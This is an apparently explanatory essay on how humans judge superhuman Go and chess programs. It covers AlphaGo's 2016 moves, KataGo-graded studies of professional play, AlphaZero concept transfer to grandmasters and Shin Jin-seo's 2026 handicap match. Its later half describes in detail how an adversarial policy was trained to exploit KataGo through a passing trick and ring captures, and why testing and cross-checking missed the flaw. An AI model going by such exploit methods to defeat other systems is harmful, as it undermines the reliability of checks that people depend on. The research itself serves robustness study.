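What the commentators saw in game 2 made them worse at spotting AlphaGo's mistakes in game 4. ZME Science (2016) reports that they noticed several moves they would normally have called errors but held back, because AlphaGo had played very unusual moves before and won. Kasparov had given Deep Blue the same kind of credit when he resigned a drawable game. Their caution was reasonable, because if a player's strange moves have usually turned out well, the next one probably will too. But a commentator who applies this rule to every strange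 move will miss every real blunder until the position has visibly collapsed.

Showing the commentators AlphaGo's win estimate live would not have helped them much. Hassabis reported that AlphaGo was confident from midway through game 2, so they would have seen a high estimate, which was right. In game 4 they would have seen an estimate of about 70% at move 79, which was wrong, but they could not have known that from the number alone.

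Game 5 shows how easily AlphaGo's win-rate estimate can be misused. AlphaGo had White, and many live commentaries had found a way for it to come out ahead in a fight on the left side. Instead, at move 58, it played an exchange that let its own group die. In *Game 5*, a commentary published by DeepMind, Fan (2016) asks whether this was another critical blunder. He concludes that AlphaGo was not confused as it had been in game 4, because the win rate had barely changed. That inference is weak on its own, because the win rate hadn't moved at move 79 of game 4 either.

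Fan had better evidence, though, because he could say what AlphaGo got in return. The dead stones on the left made a sequence at the bottom work that would have failed earlier. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning also kept rising, from 56% at move 26 to above 70% by move 68 and 92% by move 144, and it won. Fan still thought move 58 foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move. He concluded that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game early but was by no means behind. A program that maximises its chance of winning can give up points with little effect on that chance, so a judge who counts points will find errors that don't show up in the result.

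Misreading this episode may have hurt Lee's play. Fan thinks the unexpected gain on the left made Lee feel superior, and that this was the main reason he retreated to safety at move 79 of that game instead of pushing out into the centre, as he usually would. Fan is guessing at Lee's state of mind, but he was in Seoul for the match and had lost to AlphaGo himself.

Even when it knew the result and had the program's data, DeepMind couldn't always tell whether a move was a mistake. Hassabis's diary entry for game 5 mentions an early move by AlphaGo that "looked like a mistake, but could have been a creative and effective new move". In the same entry, Redmond compares move 48 to the mistake in game 4.

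Experts were much better placed to catch AlphaGo's tactical error at move 79 than to judge its strategic idea at move 37. The value of move 37 depended on how stones across one side of the board would work together over the rest of the game, and no short sequence could confirm or refute it. Showing that move 79 was a mistake took only one alternative reply and the fighting that followed, and people found that reply within a day. However, experts were focused on Lee's brilliant move, and several of them didn't examine the reply that would have beaten it.

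### "Move 37" as a label

Ten years on, move 37 is better known than Lee's move 78, at least outside Korea. Hassabis's anniversary essay of 10 March 2026 opens with move 37 and doesn't mention move 78 or the game that AlphaGo lost. He writes that commentators first thought move 37 was a mistake, and that the move showed an AI system going beyond imitating human experts to find new strategies. At a meeting with Lee in Seoul that April, he picked it as the most amazing moment of the match. The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun noted in its anniversary report that people still call move 78 divine.

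In the essay, Lee writes that AlphaGo's greatest lesson was a preview of the AI era, a "roadmap from the future", and he doesn't discuss any particular move. The day before the essay appeared, he tried a Go program at the hotel where the match took place. A Korean start-up's AI agents had assembled the program in about 20 minutes around an open-source engine, and he told The Korea Herald that it seemed to have surpassed the AlphaGo he faced in 2016. By the April meeting he was warning people not to let AI take the lead in their thinking.

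"Move 37" has become a general name for an AI output that surprises experts and turns out to be right. Hassabis uses it this way when he writes that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, had "its own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. The comparison makes the Go move seem better verified than it is. Anyone can check a method for multiplying matrices by expanding the algebra, but nobody has ever been able to check move 37 like that. The best available evidence for it is that another program would have played nearly the same move.

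People use "move 37 moment" only for surprises that worked, not for mistakes such as AlphaGo's move 79 in game 4, which some professionals failed to notice. Google gave odds of 1 in 10,000 that a human would play each of move 37 and Lee's move 78, but later analysis supports move 37 and refutes move 78. An expert who sees a new output as unexpected as move 37 learns that people rarely produce such things, but still has to find out whether it is good.

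## Professionals who learned from the machines

The commentators in Seoul in 2016 had no strong program to consult. About a year later, professionals could run one at home, and they have trained with such programs ever since. In principle, a judge weaker than a program can study it until its surprising moves become familiar, and can then tell the good ones from the mistakes.

Whether professionals who learned from a program can judge its play depends on what they learned. A player can copy a program's move when the same position comes up again. Predicting a move is harder, because the player must name the program's choice in a position they have never seen. A player who understands a move knows why it is good and what change on the board would make it bad. Prediction alone is not much use for judging, because someone who could predict KataGo perfectly would also predict its blunders and take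 them for good moves.

### Seventy-one years of professional moves

The largest body of evidence comes from game records. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, took 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games, and used KataGo to grade them. (Minkyu Shin, the lead author, is not the player Shin Jin-seo, who appears below.) For each position, KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations, picked its own best move, and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The grade, which they call the Decision Quality Index, is

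$$\text{DQI} = 100 - (W_{\text{program}} - W_{\text{human}})$$

where both win rates are percentages. If KataGo's move would leave a 52% chance of winning and the professional's move leaves 49.5%, the professional's grade is 97.5. Matching KataGo's choice earns 100.

Shin and colleagues then estimated an effect for each calendar year, controlling for differences between players. The estimates were nearly flat from 1950 to 2016, although the researchers had expected gradual progress. The estimates rose sharply after AlphaGo's match and the release of strong programs in 2017.

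The average gain for a move in a familiar sequence is about 0.6 percentage points of win rate, and these gains add up from one move to the next. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a player who loses 0.6 points less per move would be roughly 18 points better off by move 60 against the same opponent, on KataGo's estimate. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reviews other work on the same question by Choi and co-authors, in which the gain exceeded half a point within a year and levelled off at two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

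To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues looked in each game for the first move that produced a sequence no earlier game in the database contained. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game whose first new move was move 10 scored 50. This score should fall over time as more sequences are played, and for decades it did, but it jumped after the programs arrived. The quality gap between new and familiar moves also shrank. Other things being equal, new moves graded about 0.61 points worse than familiar ones before 2016 and only about 0.09 points worse afterwards.

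Other things may have changed in professional Go around 2016, so the timing of the improvement doesn't prove that the programs caused it. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci describe a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new open-source programs and didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

The finding about novelty needs more qualification. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, mainly through the first two moves of each. If mirror images and rotations are counted as the same, players have tried only 256 two-move openings, and eight of them account for 90% of the games. The year-to-year change in the mix of openings spiked in 2018, then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared,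 whereas many had appeared in the early twentieth century.

The two results are compatible. Shin and colleagues counted any departure from a known sequence, including a small one at move 12, and their data end in 2021. Beheim asked whether players were starting their games differently, and had three more years of data, during which the excitement faded. Professionals seem to have changed many details within openings they already played.

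### KataGo as the examiner

Every grade in the study by Shin and colleagues came from KataGo, which is also one of the programs professionals train with, so the evidence is partly circular. If professionals come to play more like KataGo, their grades will rise whether or not their moves are better.

Game results can't measure whether the profession as a whole has improved. Professionals mostly play one another, and each win is another player's loss, so if everyone improves at the same rate, the average score remains one half. Elo ratings have the same limitation because they only measure differences between players. Measuring the profession's progress over 71 years requires a fixed standard, and a program is the only standard clearly stronger than the players.

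The circularity probably does little harm when the index is used to measure average quality. KataGo beats the best professionals without a handicap, so its preferred moves must be better than theirs most of the time, and a large rise in the grades it gives is hard to explain without real improvement. The index is misleading only in positions that KataGo misjudges, where it raises the grade of a professional who copies the mistake and lowers the grade of one who finds the refutation. No one could detect these errors from the 5.8 million graded moves alone.

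Using a second program as the grader would catch some of these cases, but not errors that both programs share, such as the reply to Lee Sedol's wedge that AlphaGo and Leela Zero both chose. A better check would be whether, among professionals of the same period, the player with the higher grades in a game wins it more often. That would test the grades against actual results, but only on average and only in positions that professionals reach.

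Beheim offers some independent support for the standard itself. Programs in the line of AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, yet they mostly settled on families of openings that professionals already used. Human opening theory developed separately, over centuries of play and argument, so both are probably close to right, at least on the first few moves.

### Did they only memorise?

Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of all the human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but when they excluded those moves, the rise in quality after 2016 remained. By move 21, 99% of games have departed from every earlier sequence in the database, so a memorised answer is seldom available, yet quality also improved between moves 21 and 50. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line improved too. Finally,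 they added 600,000 moves from games that a program played against itself, dated just before AlphaGo's match, so that any move borrowed from those games would no longer count as new. The jump in novelty hardly changed.

This is good evidence against pure copying but weaker evidence of understanding, because a player can pick up a program's habits without knowing why they work. Someone who has noticed that programs invade corners early, or give less weight than people do to solid-looking positions, will choose better moves in unfamiliar positions too, and would pass all of these tests. Shin and colleagues claim only that memorising can't be the whole explanation, and leave open how the programs brought about the change.

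*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) describes a replay of 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The program chose the same move as the human player more often in later games, with a steep increase from 2017. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that people were also copying the programs' solutions and keeping them in use.

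Go players deferred to authority long before they had programs to defer to. Beheim recounts that in 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised the eighth move of a particular opening. The move had been growing in popularity and had a respectable win rate, but it disappeared from professional play shortly afterwards. Go Seigen may have been right, but once everybody stops playing a move, no new results can show he was wrong. The same applies when everybody drops a move because KataGo rates it two points lower.

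Play may also have become less varied. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) sum up the effect of AI in the subtitle of *The dual edges of AI* as "Advancing knowledge while reducing diversity". Beheim's data are less clear. Opening diversity was at its lowest around 2012, before AlphaGo, and rose moderately when the programs arrived. He links the low diversity of recent decades to the player community's shift from many small groups to a few very large ones.

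### AlphaZero's concepts and four grandmasters

Game records can show that players changed, but not what any player understood. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues started with the machine instead, extracting ideas from AlphaZero's chess network and trying to teach them to some of the best players in the world. The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), appeared 17 months after the preprint.

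On the way from a position to a move, AlphaZero's network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction among those numbers, written as a vector $v$. To find one, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a line that it examined and rated clearly lower. If AlphaZero prefers a line because the line contains more of something, such as active pieces, there should be a direction along which the activations are higher at every step of that line. They look for the simplest such direction:

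$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred and the rejected line. $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, and keeping it small pushes most entries to zero. As written, a vector of zeros also satisfies the conditions, so the calculation needs some margin to exclude it. For a plan to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

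This procedure yields many vectors, most of them useless. Schut and colleagues restricted the search to positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, reasoning that whatever separated the two must have been learned late and be hard to learn. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. As a control, they trained the same network on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned the concept more slowly. Requiring a student that hadn't yet learned the concept eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

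The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and kept a concept only if the activation patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than those from human games. This removed another 27.1%. "Novel" therefore means poorly represented in the network's encoding of human games. That is a reasonable stand-in for "unknown to grandmasters", but it isn't the same thing, and the grandmasters did comment on familiar ingredients in the plans.

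The preprint lists four grandmasters as participants: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Their scores are anonymous. Each player first solved 12 or 16 puzzles without help, four for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's chosen move and part of its calculation. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

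| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Of the 13 concepts, the players did better on eight after study, the same on three and worse on two.

Every player improved, but the experiment was small and the statistics are weaker than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. The 13 concepts produced eight gains, three ties and two declines, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the ordinary standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.32. The average gain is still more than two and a half times that minimum, so it is probably not luck. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

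It's less clear what the improvement consists of. After a dozen puzzles whose answers were all quiet, odd-looking moves, a strong player might start looking for such moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and reply that top players search for non-obvious ideas anyway. The natural control would have some grandmasters study AlphaZero positions unrelated to the concepts in the final test. They ran such a control on the pupil network but not on the grandmasters, presumably because their time is scarce.

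A puzzle also counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well players predicted that move. A grandmaster who correctly rejected AlphaZero's move would get no credit. Schut and colleagues report in the preprint that, in the final test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose another. They attribute this to overthinking and the pull of familiar strategies. That may be so, but the scoring can't distinguish a player who lost confidence in the move from one who had a good objection to it.

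The written comments are the best evidence of understanding. In one position the natural move is to bring White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, inviting Black to chase it with a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The detour leaves Black's king slightly weaker. In one line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop four moves after the bishop goes to g5. That sacrifice leaves White better only because the pawn is on h6; otherwise White would be lost. The grandmaster had chosen the natural move, but after seeing AlphaZero's lines could explain what the detour gained, including how the pawn on h6 would help White open lines with a pawn advance. This player went from solving none of four puzzles on that concept to solving two of four.

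In another case, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance to g4, before any study, but missed part of the plan behind it, which involved a queen move and a slow advance of two pawns. On a related puzzle in the final test, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move because of a rook reply that AlphaZero evaluated as harmless. The first answer counted as correct and the second as wrong, although the player may have understood the idea about equally well both times.

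### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, 2026

Both studies used a program to decide which human moves were good. A match against the program doesn't require judging individual moves, since the final score decides the winner. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul. He had two handicap stones in every game, whereas Lee Sedol had played AlphaGo on even terms. Some headlines left out the handicap, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

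Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* values the two stones at roughly 18 points. The time limits also favoured Shin Jin-seo. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during his turns, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. KataGo could still search extensively within that limit. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that it can examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, and Wang and colleagues estimated that it passes the best humans at around 128 visits.

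Shin lost the first game on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* puts his estimated chance of winning above 99% at one stage, before he made an error in the lower-right corner. The paper's report on the second game, *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, adds that he had also struggled with an unfamiliar approach move.

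On 19 July he steered the opening into a long standard sequence that professionals call the "AlphaGo joseki" (a joseki is an established series of moves, usually in a corner). He played more than 50 moves of it from memory without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to create complications. He had said beforehand that he would avoid fighting as much as possible, but at move 102, after checking that he had enough time left to calculate, he cut a large white group in two and attacked it. He had to work out this attack himself because no memorised sequence covered it. He won by 4.5 points.

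In the third game, on 21 July, he took territory, kept away from complicated fights and won by 11.5 points.

The win-rate estimates from this match show a limit of the grades in the first study. Before the first move of each game, the broadcast gave Shin Jin-seo a 99% chance of winning. Yet he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with two stones, and he lost the first game. The 99% is roughly the chance that a program would win from his side of the board. KataGo's grades for professional moves rest on the same kind of estimate, so a move can earn a high grade because it works for a player who will find every follow-up. For a human who won't, a slightly lower-rated but simpler move may be better. Shin Jin-seo seems to have had this in mind. Tiền Phong's *Một 'bước đi thần thánh' vượt xa trí tuệ nhân tạo*, a Vietnamese report on the match, quotes him as saying that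 it is very dangerous to let the estimate drop below 98%.

He was cautious about the result. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes him as saying "I still can't say with confidence that I can consistently beat KataGo" with two stones. Three games are too few to show whether he can, because a player who wins only 30% of such games would still win at least two out of three about 22% of the time. Before the match he had said that beating a program in an even game was currently impossible.

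Opinions differ on the size of the gap. Some analysts had suggested that a six-stone handicap might be necessary, according to The Korea Times, and many experts thought a single win for Shin Jin-seo would be a success. As a rough measure, if two stones are worth 18 points, KataGo made up about 13.5 of them in the second game and 6.5 in the third. But a player who is ahead gives up points for safety, and Shin observed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, so the final margins may understate how much stronger it is.

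The match is also weak evidence that professionals have caught up at all, because nobody knows how the best player of 2016 would have done with two stones against the KataGo of 2026. The professional Park Jung-sang, who commentated on the match, thinks that without ten years of training with programs even three stones would have been difficult. He is well placed to judge, and his view fits the graded moves, but no such match was played to test it.

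The Guangzhou report describes a habit that could make players worse judges of a program's play. When a program starts a fight or leaves an unsettled group of its own undefended, its opponent can be almost sure that the program has worked out an answer, so strong players tend to avoid the fight. That is sensible for someone protecting an 18-point lead, and mostly correct. But it means they rarely test whether the neglected group is really safe, and by the time of this match an amateur had already beaten KataGo after giving it nine stones.

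## KataGo beaten by a program that loses to amateurs

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, beat KataGo after giving it nine handicap stones. He learned the method by studying the games of a program that the team had trained solely to beat KataGo. That program won nearly every game against KataGo at settings where KataGo is far stronger than any professional, but it lost to another member of the team, a novice at Go.

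The team chose KataGo, the strongest Go program that the public could download, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

### Training against a frozen opponent

On the board, the attacking program, which Wang and colleagues call the adversary, could only place a stone or pass, like any player. It could also submit any position to KataGo's network and get back the move probabilities and the estimated chance of winning, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network. Anyone can query a copy of KataGo this way on a home computer. KataGo stayed fixed throughout, so it learned nothing from its losses.

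In self-play, a program learns from both sides of each game. Wang and colleagues instead had the adversary play against KataGo and trained it only on its own turns, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's (6 blocks of layers against 40) and started from random weights. The random start made training more likely to find odd strategies that worked against KataGo, and less likely to just produce a better Go player.

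A player that moves at random loses every game to KataGo, so it learns almost nothing from the results alone. But the adversary's network also learned to predict details such as which side would own each point at the end, which it could learn from lost games as well as won ones. The team also used a curriculum, a series of gradually harder opponents. KataGo's developer publishes saved versions of KataGo's network from all stages of its training, and the adversary began against an early, weak one. When it won more than half its games, the team moved it on to the next version. Once it reached the strongest network, they raised KataGo's visits up to 131,072 per move, requiring a 75% win rate before each increase. The main attack went through 28 stages.

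The adversary also needed a different kind of search. An ordinary program predicts the opponent's replies with its own policy network, which makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's search instead drew KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network. This requires little computation, but it treats KataGo as a player that moves without looking ahead. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search wherever KataGo is to move in the tree. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, that takes about 2.5 million position evaluations per move, so Wang and colleagues mostly used the faster version.

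Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, had proposed much the same procedure as a way of measuring programs. If one player never changes, a two-player game becomes a one-player problem, and standard training methods can look for the best reply. They argued that exploitability alone is too coarse a measure in a game like chess. A strong program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. The two differ in how much training an opponent needs before it starts winning.

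Timbers and colleagues first tested the method on games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. In Leduc poker, a toy card game, it recovered between 86% and almost 100% of the true exploitability of a player that acts at random. They then used it against a copy of AlphaZero that they had trained themselves. Wang and colleagues report that the resulting attacker won 90% of its Go games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Nobody has tested the copy against people. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength in three ways, and the results ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly better than the best human. A win over KataGo at thousands of visits would leave no doubt that the opponent was superhuman.

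### The passing trick

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of about 20 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary beat KataGo by taking one corner of the board and scattering a few hopeless stones through the rest, which it left to KataGo. It then passed, and KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules the scattered stones stayed on the board, so KataGo could not count the empty points around them, while the adversary counted its whole corner. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its final move, its value network always gave it a better than 99.5% chance of winning and on average predicted a win by about 134 points, although passing next would make it lose by about 86.

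KataGo would have won under human scoring, so some observers suspected that it had passed because its developer had set it up to play as people do. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off all such features, and that KataGo had trained on these rules more than on most others. Passing was therefore a real error, but one about when to stop playing, and a little search removes it. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary could still win 88% of games with its more compute-intensive search. It won 8% at 16 visits and could no longer exploit KataGo at 32.

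The team then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when all its legal moves lay inside territory it could never lose. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, which was about as strong as the original. But the patch created a new weakness. In a standoff called seki, whoever plays first loses stones, so both sides should pass. The patched KataGo was not allowed to pass, so it played and lost its stones. Another adversary, which the team had started from an early KataGo network, learned to win by setting up such standoffs, but it lost to the unpatched KataGo.

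### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a completely different attack, which works against deep search as well. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these games:

| KataGo's setting | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patched, no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched, 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched, 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
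| Unpatched, 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched, 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo passes the best humans at roughly 128 visits, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on good home hardware. The last two win rates are less precise than the others, because 36 wins in 50 games is consistent with a true win rate from about 58% to 83%. To finish those games in reasonable time, the team ran many parts of KataGo's search at once, which weakens the program somewhat for a given number of visits.

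Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. Most of that computation went into KataGo's deep searches in the later stages of training. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The computation percentages are probably a little high, because the team's estimate of the computation used to train KataGo is a lower bound.

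Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed one typical game move by move. The adversary played White against KataGo, which played Black with 1,600 visits. White opened so poorly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10, and a strong human would also have preferred Black's position. At move 20 White began building a small group in one quarter of the board, in a shape that can't make two eyes and that any player would call dead. Elsewhere White stayed near the edges and let KataGo take the centre. Pelrine thinks this helped White later, because a program that is already strong in an area can safely ignore several enemy moves there.

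KataGo surrounded the small group with stones that formed a closed ring. From move 74 White used the "dead" stones and slowly closed in on the ring from outside, which took more than 100 moves. By the end, the black ring enclosed the small white group, and a net of white stones enclosed the ring. Unless Black broke through the net or captured some of the white stones on either side of the ring, White could fill the ring's liberties one by one and capture all of it.

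Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a single ordinary move. Pelrine thinks someone who had played for only a few months might have found it. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 the ring was lost. The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black could not catch up.

Because the adversary gives away most of the board to set the trap, its games end in lopsided scores. The project's web page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists eight games against KataGo at 10 million visits. The adversary won six of them by between 89 and 168 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. Pelrine also reviewed ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits. In every one, the adversary had produced a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring but didn't, in some cases because its search assumed that KataGo wouldn't detect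 the danger in time.

### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu, KataGo's creator, gave the most detailed explanation in a comment under a post from early 2023, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network has many layers, and in each layer a point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours. The simplest way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. If a stone receives a total of three from its neighbour to the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes a total of four to its neighbour to the west.

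This gives the right answer for a group with ends, but in a ring the total can return to the stone where it started and go round again. Suppose a ring has seven liberties. The total is seven after one lap, 14 after two and 21 after three. If the ring's owner needs ten moves to capture the surrounding stones, the owner would win the race with 14 or 21 liberties but loses it with seven. The network therefore treats the ring as safe long after it is in danger, and plays elsewhere.

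The best evidence that the ring causes the error comes from small edits to a position. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring. This shifted the score by at most one point and didn't affect the best next moves or the status of any group, but it drastically changed the evaluations given by many versions of KataGo. In similar tests, Wu found that the error disappeared when the surrounding stones didn't link back to themselves, even if the inner group was still surrounded. Inside the network, the difference between ring and broken ring showed up mainly in a few groups of numbers in one late layer.

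The post's author doubted that double counting could fully explain the losses, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that his explanation predicts this, since those problems contain no large ring. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common enough for the network to recognise directly. He was more than 70% confident in his explanation, though he said the details might be wrong. Other commenters blamed self-play, which need not remove every exploitable weakness. The two explanations are compatible, since a network that has trouble learning rings will also rarely encounter them when it plays only itself.

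More search helps, but only partly. Pelrine picked ten positions from lost games, each at the last point where KataGo could still have won, and reran KataGo on them. With 1,600 visits it chose a losing move in all ten, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. But the adversary had by then learned to set traps that take longer to close. Against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the deciding mistake, compared with 6.4 against weaker search. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at a million, and it chose a losing move in all five. If the value network is wrong about nearly every position in the tree, more visits don't help until the search reaches the capture.

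### The novice and the nine stones

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, played the ring-building adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. The team also put the ring-building adversary on KGS, a public Go server, for a month. It played over 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

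The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, yet a novice whom any professional would easily beat wins against the adversary. The adversary's search still predicted replies with KataGo's network when it played people, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have made much difference, since the adversary does poorly even against older versions of KataGo.

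Pelrine then tried the strategy himself. He is a strong amateur, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess by the post's estimate. He studied the adversary's game records beforehand and played without computer help. According to the project's page *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on KGS. He captured the ring in the remaining game too, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

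He then gave JBXKata005 handicaps of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. At move 141 of the nine-stone game, his encirclement of the ring had many gaps, and the program could easily have saved its group or captured important white stones, but it did neither. Wang and colleagues say that a professional with nine extra stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, almost every time.

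In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo by two games to one. Lantz's interview with the Go teacher Nate Morse in *go lives* suggests that this was a respectable result. Morse says that FineArt, a strong Chinese program, wins about 90% of its online games against professionals who start with two stones. Pelrine would expect to lose to any of those professionals, yet he gave a program of the same kind a nine-stone handicap and won. The two matches measured different things. Shin mostly tried to play well and keep his lead, against a version of KataGo that had trained for years on ring positions. Pelrine steered toward the one kind of position that his opponent couldn't judge, using moves that would lose to a competent human.

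### The same weakness in other programs

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search predicted KataGo's replies even when it was playing another program. It still won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both at settings where they are probably superhuman. One commenter under the post took these low figures to mean the weakness was mainly KataGo's. Tony Wang replied that a player who scored 3.5% against the world's top human would rank among the top 250, and that he could beat the adversary himself. The commenter then withdrew the claim.

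Direct tests support Wang. Wu set up ring positions by hand for Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero, and all three badly misjudged them. A video that Tony Wang cites shows the Chinese programs FineArt and Golaxy making the same error, and people have since used the ring attack to beat FineArt, ELF and Sai. Different teams built these programs, but they used similar networks and training methods.

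This weakens one of the most natural checks on a superhuman program, which is to compare its judgments with another program's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that KataGo and Leela Zero each misjudge one position in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same position once in a million, so their agreement is very strong evidence. If they misjudge the same positions, both will be wrong once in 1,000, and checking one against the other adds nothing. Most pairs of programs are presumably somewhere in between, but a user can't tell where from how often they agree, because they would agree on nearly every position in either case.

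A much weaker program can judge these positions better than KataGo. Across the 250 sampled games with the passing trick, the adversary's value network put its chance of winning at 98.6% just before the end, and the adversary won 98.8% of the games. KataGo's network gave KataGo a near-certain win. The adversary's training had included many thousands of such positions, while KataGo's had included very few.

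### How it stayed hidden for years

In the games it lost to a ring capture, KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Someone who used KataGo to review such a position would have seen it rated as a near-certain win for the program. AlphaGo's estimate had also failed to reflect its mistake against Lee Sedol, but for only eight moves.

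The position also almost never arises in ordinary games. Wu estimates that fewer than one game in 1,000 has a large ring that isn't already safe for other reasons. In top professional play, a notable case appears only every few years, and Go commentators usually report it as news.

An invented example shows how much testing can miss. Suppose a program misjudges a type of position that occurs once in 20,000 ordinary games. The chance that 1,000 test games contain no such position is

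$$\left(1-\frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.95$$

The tester will most likely see no failure, and can then say with 95% confidence that the program fails in fewer than about 0.3% of games like those in the test. But an opponent who knows about the position and can bring it about in eight games out of ten will win 80% of the time, however rarely the position arises in ordinary play.

Self-play can also fail to expose the error. At a rate of one in 20,000 games, these positions would have come up about 2,850 times in KataGo's 57 million training games. But the same network plays both sides. If it judges the ring to be safe, it has little reason to attack the ring when it has the other colour, so many of those games would end without exposing the error. A human player exploring on purpose would also have been put off, because the attack starts by giving away most of the board, and KataGo's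 analysis would have marked nearly every move of it as a mistake.

### Failures that people already knew about

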